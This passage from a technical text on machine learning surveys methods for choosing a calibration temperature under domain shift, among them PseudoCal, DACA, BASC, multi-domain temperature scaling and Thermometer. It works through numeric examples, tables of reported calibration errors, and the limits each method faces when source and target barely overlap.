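The method doesn't need density ratios, so it avoids the problem of large weights. It still assumes covariate shift, and Dong and colleagues explicitly exclude label shift. One can check the head on held-out source examples, preferably those most like the target. If it is reliable there, it also provides a simpler way to recalibrate a frozen model. One can average $g(x)$ over the target inputs at each confidence level to estimate the accuracy at that level, then fit a temperature to these estimates. In the easy/hard example, the average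 is 66% and the fitted temperature is 3.02, the same as the oracle's. For target inputs unlike anything in the source, the head has to extrapolate, and neither source labels nor unlabelled target inputs can show whether it does so correctly.

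## Choosing the temperature from the target's own predictions

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model rarely receives the developer's training scans, so it can't weight source examples or train an extra head on source labels. Several methods choose a temperature using only the model, unlabelled target inputs and, in some cases, a second model.

The model's outputs are not enough by themselves to choose a temperature. If we treat every prediction as the true label, all predictions count as right, and the NLL keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *PseudoCal* on nine adaptation tasks. Each time, the ECE almost exactly equalled the model's error rate, as expected if the model were 100% confident in every prediction. If we instead draw labels from the model's own probabilities, the best temperature is 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged.

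More generally, two targets can have the same inputs but different true labels. A method that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs returns the same temperature for both, so if the model's accuracy differs between them, that temperature must be wrong for at least one. Every such method therefore needs an assumption about the model's errors to replace the missing labels.

### Unsupervised Temperature Scaling

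An early attempt, Unsupervised Temperature Scaling (UTS), comes from Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*. Every target input counts towards every class, with a weight for how likely it is to belong there:

$$T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_i \sum_k W_k(x_i)\,\log\,\text{softmax}(z_i/T)_k.$$

The predicted class gets a weight of 1. Any other class $k$ gets a weight equal to its odds, $p_k/(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the model's own estimate of the class's probability after dividing the logits by a preliminary temperature $t$.

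This is circular. Suppose there are two classes and an input has probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature $t$. Its weights are 1 and 0.25, which are in the same ratio as the probabilities. The loss then compares the probabilities at $T$ with those at $t$, and it is smallest when $T = t$. So the fit returns the temperature that went into the weights. (With more classes the match is only approximate.)

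Only the choice of $t$ uses outside information. Mozafari and colleagues assume that the class frequencies are known and the same as in the source, and choose $t$ so that the total weight of each class matches its frequency. But knowing the class frequencies may not help determine accuracy. When worse cameras make the earlier two-class classifier less accurate, it still assigns half of the inputs to each class, so its average probability for class 1 is 50% at every temperature.

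A second problem with the published matching condition is that each input's weights add up to more than 1, while the class frequencies add up to exactly 1. Under a literal reading, the closest match gives no weight to any class except the predicted one, which again treats every prediction as correct. The reported results rule out such extreme temperatures, so the code presumably doesn't follow the condition as written.

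In tests without a domain shift, UTS lowered the NLL for all twelve combinations of network and data set. The improvement was between 7% and 95% of what temperature scaling with labels achieved, with a median of about 79%. On rotated, displaced or noisy images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mozafari and colleagues report a better Brier score than with the source temperature, and one close to the score with a temperature fitted on target labels. These distortions leave the class frequencies unchanged, as the method requires.

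### PseudoCal: errors on blended images

PseudoCal, an early version of the method in *Pseudo-Calibration*, creates a data set on which the model makes mistakes that one can count without labels:

1. Run the model on the target images and record the predicted classes.
2. Pair up images with different predicted classes and blend each pair pixel by pixel, with 65% of one image and 35% of the other. This kind of blending is known as mixup.
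3. Label each blend with the predicted class of its 65% image.
4. Run the model on the blends and fit $T$ to these labels by ordinary temperature scaling.
5. Divide the logits of the real target images by that $T$.

Right answers lower the fitted temperature and wrong answers raise it. Two data sets with the same pattern of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence therefore have the same best temperature, even if their images are quite different.

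Second, Hu and colleagues expect the blends to have roughly the same pattern as the real target because they rely on the cluster assumption, that a good decision boundary runs between clusters of similar inputs. The model is then usually right about inputs deep inside a cluster and often wrong about those near the boundary. Mixing in 35% of an image from another class moves an image towards the boundary, which may change the predicted class if the image was already near the edge of its cluster, but not if it was deep inside. A wrong answer on a blend thus suggests that the model was also wrong on the main image.

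In an image-by-image check, the blend and its main image were both right or both wrong in 61% to 66% of cases. Some of this agreement occurs by chance. If blends were as accurate as real images but their errors were unrelated, the figure would be between 50% and 68%, depending on the task. The observed agreement is 6 to 13 percentage points above chance on seven tasks, and at or below chance on the other two, where the model was most accurate. However, the method can work even if individual errors match poorly, because a temperature depends on the overall pattern.

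The mixing ratio largely determines that pattern. With 100% of one image there is no blending, and $T$ goes to zero. Near 50%, the model no longer assigns many blends to the class of their main image, and $T$ becomes large. Some ratio in between will usually give the oracle temperature, but it can't be identified from unlabelled data. Hu and colleagues compared ratios using target labels and found that 60% to 70% worked best on their benchmarks. The 65% setting therefore relies partly on labels from image benchmarks, and it may not suit X-rays or tabular data.

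### When a wrong cluster escapes notice

PseudoCal doesn't use true labels. It counts the model's prediction on a blend as correct if it matches the class predicted before blending, whether or not that class was right.

Suppose a model gives every target image the same confidence and is right on 80% of them, and 80% of the blends keep their class. PseudoCal then correctly sets the confidence to 80%. Now suppose 30% of the images are replaced with sketches of wolves, all of which the model classifies as dogs. Accuracy falls to 56%, but if the sketches are as far from the decision boundary as the other images, 80% of the blends still keep their class and PseudoCal leaves the confidence at 80%. It misses these errors because the model makes them confidently. If the sketches were close to the boundary between dog and wolf, more of the blends would change class and PseudoCal would lower the confidence.

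Something like this may have happened on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings in 1,000 classes. With a model adapted by SHOT, PseudoCal lowered the ECE from 34.7% to 8.4%, close to the oracle temperature's 4.4%. With a model adapted by DINE, which has access only to the source model's predictions, PseudoCal lowered the ECE from 58.9% to 47.8%, while the oracle temperature gave 5.9%. The DINE model classified only 22% of the drawings correctly, so an ECE of 47.8% means its average confidence was still around 70% after recalibration.

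Hu and colleagues warn that the method can fail when predictions are about as bad as random guesses. The warning is too mild, since an accuracy of 22% is more than 200 times that of random guessing among 1,000 classes. They also say PseudoCal is effective on these drawings despite an accuracy of about 30%. That claim holds for SHOT but not for DINE.

PseudoCal can also make a model's calibration slightly worse if the model was already nearly calibrated. For one adaptation method on the small Office-31 benchmark, the average ECE on one target domain rose from 4.6% to 6.6%.

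### Starting from an estimate of accuracy

Another approach is to estimate the target accuracy first. In the easy/hard example, an estimate of 66% is all one needs to obtain the oracle temperature of 3.02. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes such a method, Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration. It takes an accuracy estimate $\tilde A_q$ from unlabelled target inputs and chooses the $T$ that minimises

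$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\,A_{p,m}\cdot\frac{\tilde A_q}{A_p} - C_{q,m}(T)\right|.$$

Here $A_p$ is the source accuracy, $A_{p,m}$ is the source accuracy in bin $m$, and $C_{q,m}(T)$ is the average target confidence in that bin. The method therefore still needs labelled source data, but it doesn't need a density ratio.

It also assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. If overall accuracy drops from 84% to 66%, a bin with 95% accuracy on the source gets a goal of 75%. When a shift harms only the uncertain predictions, that goal is far too low. Estimating the overall accuracy on the target requires further assumptions. Projection Norm, for example, trains a new model on the old model's predictions for the target and uses the difference between the two models' parameters to predict the error.

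A single temperature may also be too crude. *DA-Cal* (2026), a paper on models that classify every pixel of an image, argues that using one temperature for all images is unrealistic when the domains differ considerably.

### Borrowing confidence from a pre-trained language model

A language model is first pre-trained to predict text, then post-trained to follow instructions and answer questions. Post-training tends to make the model overconfident, while the pre-trained version is often fairly well calibrated. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the pre-trained version to recalibrate the post-trained one without labels.

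Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), gives both models the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions. It keeps the questions on which both choose the same answer and fits the temperature of the post-trained model to the probabilities $p_k$ of the pre-trained one:

$$T = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{x\,:\,\text{same answer}}\;\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{\text{softmax}(z(x)/T)_k},$$

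where $z(x)$ are the post-trained model's logits. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities.

DACA leaves out questions on which the pre-trained and post-trained models disagree, because the pre-trained model's confidence then refers to a different answer. The pre-trained model gives the post-trained model's answer a low probability, but that answer may well be correct, since post-training usually improves accuracy. Including these questions raises the temperature too far and makes the post-trained model underconfident.

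For example, suppose the two models agree on 70% of questions with four options. When they agree, the pre-trained model's confidence is 80%, and 80% of the shared answers are right. When they disagree, the pre-trained model gives its own answer a probability of 40% and each other option 20%. Its answer is then right 40% of the time, and the post-trained model's answer is right 50% of the time. The pre-trained model is perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model's accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 71\%$. Suppose also that the post-trained model gives its chosen answer one logit and the other three options a lower one, and that these two values are the same on every question. The fitted confidence is then the average probability that the pre-trained model gives to the post-trained model's answer. Fitting on all questions gives $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$, nine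 points too low. Fitting only on the agreements gives 80%, nine points too high, because models tend to agree on easier questions.

Luo, Wang and colleagues also state that a question pushes the temperature to infinity whenever the pre-trained model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below $1/K$. This is correct for two options but not in general. Suppose the post-trained logits for four options are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the pre-trained probabilities are 20%, 78%, 1% and 1%. The post-trained model's answer then has a pre-trained probability of 20%, which is below $1/4$, but the best temperature is about 0.85. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the temperature is finite if and only if, averaged over all the questions in the fit, the mean logit weighted by the pre-trained probabilities exceeds the unweighted mean logit.

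The results on real models are good. The table shows the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Model | No scaling | DACA | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

DACA does better than fitting the temperature to labels for three of the four models, probably because each subject has its own temperature and only a few labelled questions to fit it on. The comparison doesn't show that using a pre-trained model works better than using plentiful labels.

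The pre-trained model can come from another developer. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, Gemma-3-12B helped lower the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%. Two less well calibrated pre-trained models brought it down to about 8%. For open-ended answers, Luo, Wang and colleagues ask both models whether the answer is correct and compare their probabilities of "yes". On TruthfulQA, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%.

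### Using some of the disagreements

In the four-option example, counting each disagreement as about 0.41 of a question would give 71%. Luo, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. As they added disagreements back at full weight, the ECE fell, was lowest with roughly 40% to 60% of them included, and then rose. The median rate of disagreement was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems.

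Their method, SupportCal, includes all disagreements but gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the product of two numbers. The first is the pre-trained model's probability for the post-trained model's answer, divided by its probability for its own most probable answer. The second is the average of the same ratio over one or more additional pre-trained models. In the example the first number is 0.5, so the second would have to be about 0.8 for the weight to be right, and nothing in the method ensures this.

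SupportCal had an average ECE of 5.1% on MedMCQA and 5.7% on MathQA, compared with 6.7% and 7.8% for DACA. A simpler method, which averages a model's predictions over different orders of the answer options and uses no pre-trained model, reached 7.5% on MathQA. On classifying the sentiment of tweets, SupportCal's ECE was still 15.1%, compared with 16.6% for DACA. SupportCal selects the additional models that give the most support to the post-trained model's answers, which favours models that share its mistakes as well as those that share its knowledge.

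*BaseCal* (2026) has the pre-trained model evaluate the response that the post-trained model wrote and uses the resulting probability as the confidence, so the question of what to do with disagreements does not arise. A small trained projection can approximate the pre-trained model's internal state to save computation. In its tests on free-form questions, the post-trained models of three families were consistently worse calibrated than their pre-trained versions. The method relies on this difference, which may not hold everywhere. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence from pre-trained models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they studied, which work through a problem before answering.

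### Agreement between a model's own answers

Zollo and colleagues instead use a model's agreement with itself. Their method, BASC, has the model answer each unlabelled question twice and records whether the two answers match. Isotonic regression then converts an existing score, such as the average probability of the words in the answer, into the predicted chance of a match. Once the regression is fitted, the model needs to answer each question only once.

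The chance of a match is the answer's self-consistency $S$. With $C$ for the reported confidence and $Z = 1$ for a correct answer, the calibration error satisfies

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

Zollo and colleagues prove that the average of the first term goes to zero as the number of questions grows. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many questions. The second term is the difference between self-consistency and accuracy, and adding unlabelled questions doesn't reduce it. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine out of ten attempts, that answer has a self-consistency of about 90% and an accuracy of zero.

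Across 36 combinations of model and task, BASC lowered the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. A similar method that used correctness labels reached 0.051. The unlabelled questions used to fit BASC should come from the target itself. When Zollo and colleagues fitted this version on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to another, the ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.140. A version that learns a new score from the model's internal state did better, with an ECE of 0.095.

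A small random sample of labelled target inputs would reveal a large error in BASC, as it would in PseudoCal. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 24-point gap that the wolf sketches caused.

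## Learning the temperature from several labelled domains

Suppose 20 hospitals use the same diagnostic model, each has labelled some scans, and a 21st is about to start using it. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe this kind of situation in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*. The hospitals could pool their labels and fit one temperature, but it would be right only on average. They could also fit a temperature at each hospital and look for a pattern, such as higher temperatures where the scanners are older. If the pattern holds at the new hospital, they can use it to predict a temperature there without new labels.

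The basic scheme has three steps:

1. Fit a temperature on each labelled domain.
2. Learn how these temperatures depend on features of the inputs.
3. Compute the same features in the new domain and predict its temperature.

In the easy/hard example, the best temperature is 1.21 for a labelled domain with 20% hard inputs and 1.82 for one with 50%. A straight line through these two points predicts 1.51 for a new domain with 35% hard inputs. At that temperature, the model's confidence is 79%, within a percentage point of its accuracy. For a domain with 80% hard inputs, the line predicts 2.43, which gives a confidence of 69% when the accuracy is 66%. If all inputs are hard, the confidence is seven points too high. The error grows because the true relation between the share of hard inputs and the best temperature is curved, so the line fits worse the further it extends beyond the labelled domains.

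This scheme treats each domain as one data point, whereas importance weighting weights individual labelled examples. Twenty hospitals with 1,000 labelled scans each therefore provide only 20 temperatures to learn from. However, the scheme needs no density ratio, and it can tolerate some changes that violate the assumptions of covariate shift or label shift. For example, it can handle worse cameras that make the classes harder to tell apart if some of the labelled domains also have bad cameras and the features reveal them.

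### Domains that bridge the gap

Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) study the case without any target data, labelled or unlabelled, in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*. They train a classifier on source data and recalibrate it on labelled examples from other domains, which they call calibration domains. Let $c$ be the mixture of these domains, $q$ the target and $w = q/c$. The loss $\ell$ at any temperature then satisfies

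$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_c[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_c(w)\;\mathbb{E}_c[\ell^2]}.$$

A calibration domain near the target can greatly reduce this variance. If the source and target are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 3, the average squared weight is about 8,100. Mixing the source equally with a calibration domain that has mean 2 and the same variance lowers the average to at most 5.4. Irrelevant domains dilute the useful one, which is a reason to fit more than one temperature.

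Gong and colleagues compare three methods. The set-level method fits one temperature on all the calibration domains together. The second method groups the calibration images by their features into eight or nine clusters, fits a temperature for each cluster, and gives each target image the temperature of the nearest cluster. In the easy/hard example, clusters that separate easy from hard inputs would give them confidences of 90% and 60%, which are correct for any mix. The third method uses linear regression to predict a cluster's temperature from its average features.

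They tested the methods on Office-Home and DomainNet. On Office-Home, they used one domain for training, two for calibration and one as the target. DomainNet has images in six styles and 345 classes. The table shows the ECE averaged over all targets and the ECE when the target was real photographs.

| ECE in % | Office-Home, all targets | Office-Home, photographs | DomainNet, all targets | DomainNet, photographs |
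|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 8.7 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| Source temperature | 10.5 | 6.1 | 16.9 | 11.2 |
| Set-level | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Nearest cluster | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Regression on clusters | 6.9 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Oracle temperature | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The set-level method has an average recovery fraction of 56% on Office-Home and 61% on DomainNet, where the nearest-cluster method averages 70%. On photographs, however, the set-level method is worse than both the source temperature and no scaling. In the worst case, Gong and colleagues trained a network on product pictures and calibrated it on art and clip art, and its ECE on photographs was 10.8%, compared with 4.6% without scaling.

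Gong and colleagues order the domains by realism and find the lowest calibration errors in the middle. For sketches in DomainNet, the nearest-cluster method reduced the ECE from 17.1% to 3.0%. Photographs are at one end, so the other domains are all less realistic. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet photographs, which probably makes photographs easier for them to classify and makes a temperature fitted on drawings too high for photographs.

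The regression's poor result on DomainNet is unsurprising. Its features come from a network whose second-to-last layer has 512 outputs, so it has to fit 512 coefficients to nine temperatures. Many linear functions fit all nine points exactly but can predict different temperatures elsewhere.

Gong and colleagues also report that their methods beat TransCal and Pampari and Ermon's weighting. They took the figures for those two methods from the original papers, which used different networks, and repeated the misplaced figures in the TransCal paper. The weighting methods also had no labels from additional domains, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach is better with the same data.

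### Multi-domain temperature scaling

Yu and colleagues fit a temperature $T_k$ on each domain $k$ and assign it to every labelled example from that domain. They then fit a linear regression on all these examples to predict the assigned temperature from an example's features $\phi(x)$. The regression gives each new input its own temperature without needing to know the input's domain.

A regression that minimises squared error aims at the average of the attached temperatures among inputs with the same features, which is

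$$T(x) = \sum_k P(k \mid \phi(x))\,T_k.$$

Here $P(k \mid \phi(x))$ is the probability that an input with those features came from domain $k$. The method therefore averages over domains, weighting each by how much the input resembles it. A linear function can also return values above the highest $T_k$ or below the lowest.

This works well if the domain can be identified from each input. Otherwise, the predicted temperatures are all close to the average. In the easy/hard example, both labelled domains contain easy and hard inputs. If the domains are the same size, easy inputs get a temperature of 1.44 and hard ones 1.65. This gives confidences of 80% and 77%, but their accuracies are 90% and 60%. In a new domain with 80% hard inputs, the ECE is 0.157, slightly worse than the 0.135 from one temperature fitted on the pooled data.

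Yu and colleagues' main tests suit the method better. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five severities, which makes 76 domains with the clean images included. The noise or blur is visible in each image. In the first test, the labelled domains were the clean images and severities 1 and 5, and the new domains were the severities in between, 2 to 4. In the second, only severity 5 was new, so the method had to extrapolate. Each cell gives the average ECE (%) in the new domains for no scaling, one pooled temperature and multi-domain temperature scaling.

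| Network | New severities 2 to 4 | New severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.9 / 5.7 / 4.6 | 11.5 / 8.0 / 5.9 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 / 4.9 / 4.1 | 6.4 / 10.5 / 8.3 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 6.3 / 6.5 / 4.3 | 9.1 / 11.0 / 7.7 |
| ViT-Base | 4.1 / 4.0 / 3.9 | 7.0 / 7.3 / 6.2 |

At severities between the known ones, the method has the lowest ECE for every network. Part of the remaining error is noise, because with 100 bins and about 10,000 images per domain, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of two or three points. At severity 5, the method still beats the pooled temperature each time, but for EfficientNet-B1 it is worse than no scaling. Yu and colleagues suggest that this network's training, which included altered images, made it unusually good at severe corruptions. If so, nothing in the results on milder corruptions indicated that the pattern would change.

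A few labelled domains can be enough. On microscope images of cells from different experiments, learning the temperature from four labelled experiments gave an average ECE of 5.1% to 5.4% on 14 new ones, compared with 11.8% to 13.8% for a pooled temperature. The new experiments probably differ in ways that the four already covered. On landmark photographs grouped by contributor, using 30 labelled domains improved ECE much less, for instance from 10.8% to 9.8%. More flexible regressions made little difference on the cell images, so the form of the regression seems to matter less than the choice of domains.

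### What the guarantee requires

Yu and colleagues prove a bound for any recalibration function $h$. Let $\varepsilon_k(h)$ be the average distance between the confidence that $h$ gives and the confidence from the best function for domain $k$, and let $\varepsilon_q(h)$ be the same for the target. With high probability,

$$\varepsilon_q(h) \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat\varepsilon_k(h) + \tfrac12\,d(p_\alpha, q) + \lambda + \text{sampling error}.$$

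The weights $\alpha_k$ sum to one and define a mixture $p_\alpha$ of the labelled domains. The first term is the error on those domains, and the second measures how far the mixture's inputs are from the target's. The third, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error that a single function can have on the mixture and the target. The bound uses the mixture that minimizes the sum of the second and third terms.

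Yu and colleagues point out in the published version of their paper that this sum can't exceed the sum for the pooled data or for any one domain, because these are mixtures too. Having several domains therefore helps this part of the bound even if the target is unlike all of them. But $\lambda$ depends on target labels. If the target's inputs look like a mixture of known domains but the model is less accurate on them, $d$ is zero and $\lambda$ is large, and unlabelled data can't show that $\lambda$ is large. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the regression makes the first term small. The term isn't small in the easy/hard example, because the domain can't be inferred from the input.

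### Making domains by corrupting images

A developer with only one labelled domain can make more from it. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) take labelled source images the model hasn't trained on and pixelate them at five intensities. The clean images and the five pixelated versions form six surrogate sets. The labels stay the same, so the developer can fit a temperature $T_j$ on each set in the usual way.

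To choose among the six, they compute the model's average confidence on the unlabelled target images, $\mu_q$, and on each surrogate set, $\mu_j$, all before scaling. The target gets the temperature of the set with the closest average:

$$T = T_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j |\mu_q - \mu_j|.$$

For ImageNet photographs with a mild elastic distortion, for example, the fourth surrogate set matched most closely and also gave the lowest calibration error. About 100 target images were enough to estimate the average, and comparing whole confidence distributions worked no better than comparing averages. A simpler version fits one temperature to all six sets pooled together and needs no target images.

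Matching assumes that two sets with the same average confidence need the same temperature. On ImageNet-Sketch, it reduced the ECE from 16.1% with the source temperature to 10.7%. On Office-Home with networks adapted by CDAN, it increased the average ECE from 13.9% to 14.3%. The two ECEs are identical on four of the twelve shifts, which suggests that the clean images were the closest match. On one of these shifts, from art to clip art, the network was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 28.1%, but its average confidence did not reveal the shift. The easy/hard example has the same problem, since the raw confidence is 0.88 on every possible set.

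The pooled version did better on Office-Home, averaging 12.5%. Pooling corrupted images usually raises the temperature, which helps when the model is overconfident on the target but makes calibration somewhat worse on lightly corrupted images. TransCal averaged 11.3% on the same networks, so pixelation isn't a substitute for information about a target in a different style.

### Thermometer

For a language model, each kind of question can serve as a domain. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) train a small network in *Thermometer* to predict a language model's temperature on a new task from unlabelled prompts. The network $\psi$ takes the features $\phi(x)$ that the language model computes for a prompt and returns a positive number. The temperature for task $k$ is the average over its $N_k$ prompts:

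$$\tau_k = \frac1{N_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N_k} \psi(\phi(x_n)).$$

Shen and colleagues train $\psi$ on all the labelled tasks together, without first fitting a separate temperature to each. Training minimises the NLL of the correct answers at $\tau_k$, with a mild penalty that favours temperatures near 1. Only the average of $\psi$ over a task has to be right, so $\psi$ doesn't have to identify the task from a single prompt. In the easy/hard example, averaging $\psi$ over a domain gives a temperature that is linear in the share of hard inputs. Training on the two labelled domains would therefore recover the straight line from the start of this section, which gives a temperature of 2.43 for a domain with 80% hard inputs.

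They tested Thermometer by leaving out one task at a time and training on the rest. They used 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of very different language tasks. For the free-form answers of MRQA, they trained on six data sets, tested on six others, and had the model judge whether its own answer was correct. The table compares Thermometer with a single temperature fitted on all the training tasks.

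| Average ECE in % | No scaling | One temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Fitted on the task's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 26.0 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 18.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 23.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 19.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from using any temperature learned from other tasks. Thermometer adds a clear further gain for LLaMA-2-Chat on MMLU, where every question has four options and a new subject is never very different from the rest. On the more varied BIG-bench tasks, it only ties with the single temperature for LLaMA-2-Chat but does much better for FLAN-T5-XL.

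These language models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Temperatures predicted from the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat, but $\psi$ takes one model's internal features as input and can't simply be reused with another model family. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) leaves Thermometer out of its tests for this reason and because it is unclear how to apply the method to labels of several tokens.

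Their own system, CalibFormer, works with newer models and uses only output probabilities. It needs labelled examples from the new task, which the user puts in the prompt. CalibFormer uses the language model's confidence and mistakes on these examples to predict the chance that the model's next answer is right, then finds the temperature that makes the model's confidence match that chance. It was trained on three language models and ten tasks. On eight new tasks, it reduced the average ECE of two models not used in training, from 18.3% to 6.1% for Phi-4-mini and from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

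### Whether the new domain lies among the old ones

Adding training domains helps most when there are few. Thermometer's ECE on MMLU fell sharply when Shen and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from five to ten, and more slowly between ten and 56. Variety also matters, since ten similar domains cover little more than one. Dhar and colleagues compared pairs of language model and task by how their average confidence and accuracy changed as more examples were added to the prompt. Pairs from two models and five tasks covered the new pairs poorly, while pairs from three models and ten tasks covered them adequately. They also made artificial training cases by rescaling the logits and replacing some labels, which extends the range much as pixelation does for images.

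A developer can test the range by leaving out one labelled domain at a time, as Shen and colleagues did. The average result is a poor guide to a target outside the range, because most of the left-out domains fall between others. The results for the most extreme domains are more informative, and they should include a comparison with no scaling, which revealed the failures on photographs and on severity 5.

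*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a paper on language models that answer choice, yes/no and scoring questions, fits a temperature for each question type on a separate calibration set. These temperatures did not always transfer well to a new benchmark, so as a precaution the paper replaces any temperature below 1 with 1. This prevents recalibration from making a model more confident on a new task, but it doesn't help when a temperature above 1 is too high, as it probably was for the photographs.

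## When source and target barely overlap

Labelled examples from several domains can cover parts of the target that a single source domain may miss. Suppose the source in the easy/hard example contains only easy inputs, while 80% of the target is still hard. Source accuracy is then 90%, and the source temperature of 0.91 gives every input a confidence of 90%. The model is right on only 66% of the target, so the target ECE is 0.24.

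Weighting doesn't help, because every labelled example is easy and has a density ratio of 0.2. The weights are therefore all equal, and the weighted temperature is also 0.91. No other weights would do better, because any weighted average over easy inputs gives an accuracy of about 90%. We can tell that 80% of the target is missing from the source because the true weights average 0.2 instead of 1, but we can't tell how accurate the model is there. If its accuracy on hard inputs is $a$, its target accuracy is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8a$, which could be anything from 18% to 98% with the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

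*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) describes incomplete coverage of the target by the source as typical of high-dimensional problems. The more features an input has, the more likely some of them are to separate the domains.

### A few examples decide the temperature

Now suppose 1% of the source inputs are hard. The weights are about 0.2 for easy inputs and 80 for hard ones. The weighted temperature would be right with enough labels, but with 100 labelled examples it depends on whether the sample contains a hard input and whether the model happens to get it right. The table assumes the model gets 90% of the easy examples right.

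| Hard examples among 100 | Probability | Fitted accuracy | Temperature | $n_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% | 0.91 | 100 |
| One, which the model gets right | 22% | 98% | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| One, which the model gets wrong | 15% | 18% | No finite value | 1.6 |

In the last row, the temperature grows without limit because a two-class model can't have a confidence below 50%. The other 26% of samples contain two or more hard examples, usually two or three. Even with 1,000 labelled examples, the fitted accuracy has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and about 4 with 10,000. These figures assume the weights are known. Estimating them is also harder when the domains are far apart, a problem Correia and Louizos call the density chasm.

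Clipping stabilises the result, but it can remove the whole correction. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on weighted conformal anomaly detection, clips weights to the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. If we compute those percentiles over a large sample of source examples here, the weight of every hard example falls from 80 to 0.2, and the fit returns the source temperature. The paper doesn't claim that clipping can replace missing data, and its method assumes that the source covers the target sufficiently.

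### Making the domains look alike

The usual repair is to train features on which source and target look alike, then estimate the weights from those features. With $\phi$ for the feature map, $Z = \phi(x)$ for the features and $f$ for a label predictor that uses them, the training objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\, f}\; \text{error}_p(f \circ \phi) + \alpha\, d\bigl(p(Z),\, q(Z)\bigr).$$

The first term is the error on labelled source data, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, is a distance between the source and target feature distributions. Adversarial training replaces this distance with a domain classifier, which is trained to distinguish source features from target features while $\phi$ is trained to make it fail.

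Comparing features instead of raw inputs can restore overlap lost to irrelevant differences. For example, if all the target photographs come from a camera that adds a thin black border, a domain classifier can separate the raw images perfectly. Features that ignore the border may overlap well without losing anything that affects the model's accuracy.

Park and colleagues add a small network on top of the existing classifier's features and train it adversarially. They then freeze this network and retrain the domain classifier, which gave better weights than reusing the one from adversarial training. The remaining steps are the same as without alignment. The original classifier still chooses the class, but the confidence comes from the new label predictor, so the full method can change confidences in ways that a temperature can't.

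### What alignment can hide

Alignment can also remove differences that matter. When the source has no hard inputs, the simplest way to make the domains look alike is to give hard inputs the same features as easy ones. The density ratio of the features is then 1 everywhere, and the model's confidence is still 90% on a target where it is right 66% of the time. The average weight is also 1, so it no longer reveals the lack of overlap.

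Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a more extreme case in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and 0 below it. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and 0 above it. Labelling every input between −0.5 and 1.5 as 1 and all others as 0 fits both domains perfectly.

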